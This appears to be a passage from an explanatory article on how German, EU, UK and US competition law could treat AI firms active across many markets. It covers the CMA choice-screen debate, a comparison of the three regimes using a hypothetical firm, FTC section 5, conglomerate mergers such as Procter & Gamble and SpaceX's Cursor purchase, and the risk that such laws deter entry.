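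In responses the CMA published on October 26, Google objected that assistants fall outside the search activity covered by its designation. It also said that including them could push smaller search engines off the screen and reduce traffic to websites. OpenAI supported including assistants but did not want Google to decide which competitors qualify. OpenAI's concern is reasonable, since Google would be judging applications from companies that want to replace its search engine.

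DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, objected to how the CMA would allocate places. If more than 12 companies qualified, the five most popular would get places and the CMA would choose seven others at random. With 20 qualifying companies, each of the 15 outside the top five would have about a 47% chance of appearing among the first 12. Users could open a longer list to find the rest.

The CMA would at first measure popularity by downloads from Google's app store. DuckDuckGo replied that people download general-purpose AI apps for many reasons besides search. Someone who installs ChatGPT to write code, for example, would help it win a place on a search screen. The ranking could matter a lot, since DuckDuckGo said its selection rate in France tripled after it reached the top five. DuckDuckGo's objection is one of the few in current policy debates that directly concern breadth. The CMA could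 meet it by counting searches instead of downloads. The CMA expects to decide whether to go ahead by the end of 2026.

### One AI firm under three laws

A hypothetical AI firm illustrates how much the three laws differ. It has 25% of sales in each of fifty markets and dominates none of them. Its assistant has had 60 million monthly users in the EU for three years, and 20,000 businesses sell through it. The firm is worth €200 billion and earns £1.5 billion a year in the UK.

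| | Germany's section 19a | EU Digital Markets Act | UK strategic market status |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority examines | The company as a whole | A service on the list | A digital activity |
| Is market power required? | No, but dominance counts | No | Yes, in that activity |
| Role of breadth | A direct factor | A possible factor on the qualitative route | Can support strategic significance |
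| Main obstacle | Little precedent without dominance | Whether the assistant fits a category | Modest market shares |
| Likely result | Designation possible but uncertain | Designation likely if the assistant fits | No designation |
| What the duties could cover | All fifty businesses | The assistant | The chosen activity |

In the EU, which products the Digital Markets Act (DMA) covers depends partly on how the firm packages them. If it sells the fifty tasks as abilities of one assistant, the DMA's duties could apply to all of them. Most would fall outside the law if sold as separate apps, though the DMA forbids companies from splitting up a service just to avoid its thresholds.

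If the assistant only wrote code, contracts and translations, and did not connect users with other businesses, it would be just as broad, but the firm would probably no longer meet Germany's multi-sided market condition or count as running a virtual assistant under the DMA. Both laws were written for companies that act as intermediaries between businesses and their customers, and a company's breadth matters mainly when it already has that role.

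### Section 5 of the FTC Act

The United States has no equivalent of these laws. The nearest federal power is section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair methods of competition". Only the FTC can enforce it, so rivals and customers can't sue under it. In a 2022 policy statement, the FTC said that section 5 goes beyond the Sherman and Clayton Acts and lets the agency stop unfair conduct at an early stage. It also said that it would not always need to define a market or prove market power.

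Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, would use section 5 against assistants that users can't easily replace and against AI answers that don't name their sources. A phone maker could still choose a default assistant but could not sign a contract reserving the phone's assistant button for one company. Users could reassign the button in the settings. This remedy would be simple to implement, but it would do little for people who never change their settings.

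Section 5 might also apply to an AI firm that gives rivals a worse version of its model and gains a few percentage points of market share in each of forty markets. The FTC would not have to show that the firm was close to a monopoly in any of them. It would still have to show that the conduct was unfair, and competing in forty markets is not unfair in itself.

The courts may not accept such a broad reading. In 1984 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against makers of gasoline additives, partly because the companies had acted independently and the agency had not shown that they lacked legitimate business reasons for their conduct. The 2022 statement does not bind courts, and the FTC can withdraw it, as it did in 2021 with its previous statement on section 5.

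### When a company buys its way into another market

US merger law once came close to treating a firm's breadth across markets as a harm. In 1957 Procter & Gamble, the leading maker of detergents, bought Clorox, which sold almost half of the household liquid bleach in the United States. Procter & Gamble did not make bleach, so this was a conglomerate merger, one between companies that neither compete with nor supply each other.

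The FTC ordered Procter & Gamble to sell Clorox, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in *FTC v. Procter & Gamble Co.* (1967). Procter & Gamble was one of the country's largest advertisers and received volume discounts on advertising that small bleach makers could not get. The Court thought small bleach makers would be afraid to compete hard against Procter & Gamble, and newcomers would hesitate to enter the market. The merger also removed Procter & Gamble as the company most likely to enter the bleach market by itself. The Court said possible cost savings could not make an illegal merger lawful.

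Enforcers largely abandoned this approach in the 1980s, because the cheaper advertising that worried the Court can also lower prices for customers. The DOJ and FTC revived part of it in their 2023 Merger Guidelines, warning that a merger can be illegal if it entrenches a dominant position or extends it into another market, for example by making tying or bundling possible. In February 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office, the FTC's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the guidelines would remain in effect. Courts often consult such guidelines but don't have to follow them.

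The European Commission has used a similar theory. In 2023 it blocked Booking, the hotel reservation company, from buying the flight seller eTraveli. It reasoned that selling flights would bring Booking more hotel customers and strengthen its dominance in hotel reservations. Booking challenged the decision in court.

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor shows how hard it would be to make this argument against many AI firms. SpaceX owns xAI, which develops the Grok models, and by early December 2026 SpaceX had renamed Cursor as Grok Build, according to DevOps.com. Early in the year, Cursor had roughly a quarter of the market for AI coding tools, about half the share Clorox had of the bleach market. SpaceX was not dominant in AI models, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google led in sales to businesses. Its strongest business, launching rockets, has little connection with coding tools.

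The purchase could still harm competition if SpaceX steered Cursor's customers toward Grok or removed other companies' models, because programmers would lose a popular tool that let them choose among models. But Anthropic and OpenAI can reach programmers through their own tools, and the deal may help xAI challenge them. A plaintiff would do better to make an ordinary argument about access to models and coding tools than to argue that SpaceX is in too many businesses. The *Procter & Gamble* theory would fit better if a dominant seller of office software bought the leading coding tool and could bundle the two.

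### Do these laws protect entry or deter it?

The best argument for acting before a firm dominates a market is that the harm may be irreversible by the time an authority can prove it. Section 19a lets Germany intervene earlier, while the DMA gives companies a list of duties they can prepare for. Neither law requires a long dispute over whether a chatbot competes with a search engine, a coding tool or a freelancer.

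Acting early also increases the risk of restraining the wrong company. An AI firm considering entering the bookkeeping market may be the only serious threat to a company that has 60% of it. Suppose the AI firm expects to earn €3 million a year by entering, but a rule meant to prevent power across markets would require it to spend €4 million a year making its bookkeeping tool work with competitors' products. The AI firm will stay out, and the established company will keep its customers and its power in the bookkeeping market.

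The risk that a law deters a firm from entering new markets depends on how the law assigns its costs. A firm that already pays for a compliance department doesn't save that money by staying out of a new market such as bookkeeping, so the expense should not affect its decision. Duties that grow with each new product are more likely to deter it. Section 19a can cover everything a designated company sells, but the German authority has to choose which practice to prohibit, and the company can justify that practice. The DMA's duties apply automatically, but only to the services the Commission has named. With a fixed threshold, a firm with 44 million users might also delay a launch to avoid reaching 45 million.

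A company may also delay products it has already built. In June 2026 Apple postponed its new AI version of Siri in the EU. Europa Press' *La Comisión Europea niega que la DMA bloquee Siri AI* (2026) reports that the Commission denied that the DMA was blocking it and said the delay was Apple's decision. The delay could be Apple's decision and still be partly due to the DMA, since a company may decide that complying with a rule is not worthwhile, or hold back a popular feature to put pressure on regulators.

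So far, there is more evidence that these laws help AI firms enter markets than that they keep AI firms out. The EU has ordered Google to open Android to other companies' assistants, and the UK may give those assistants a place beside Google's search engine. OpenAI supports the UK plan. If the Commission designated ChatGPT, OpenAI would have to open its own service to competitors, which would change its incentives.
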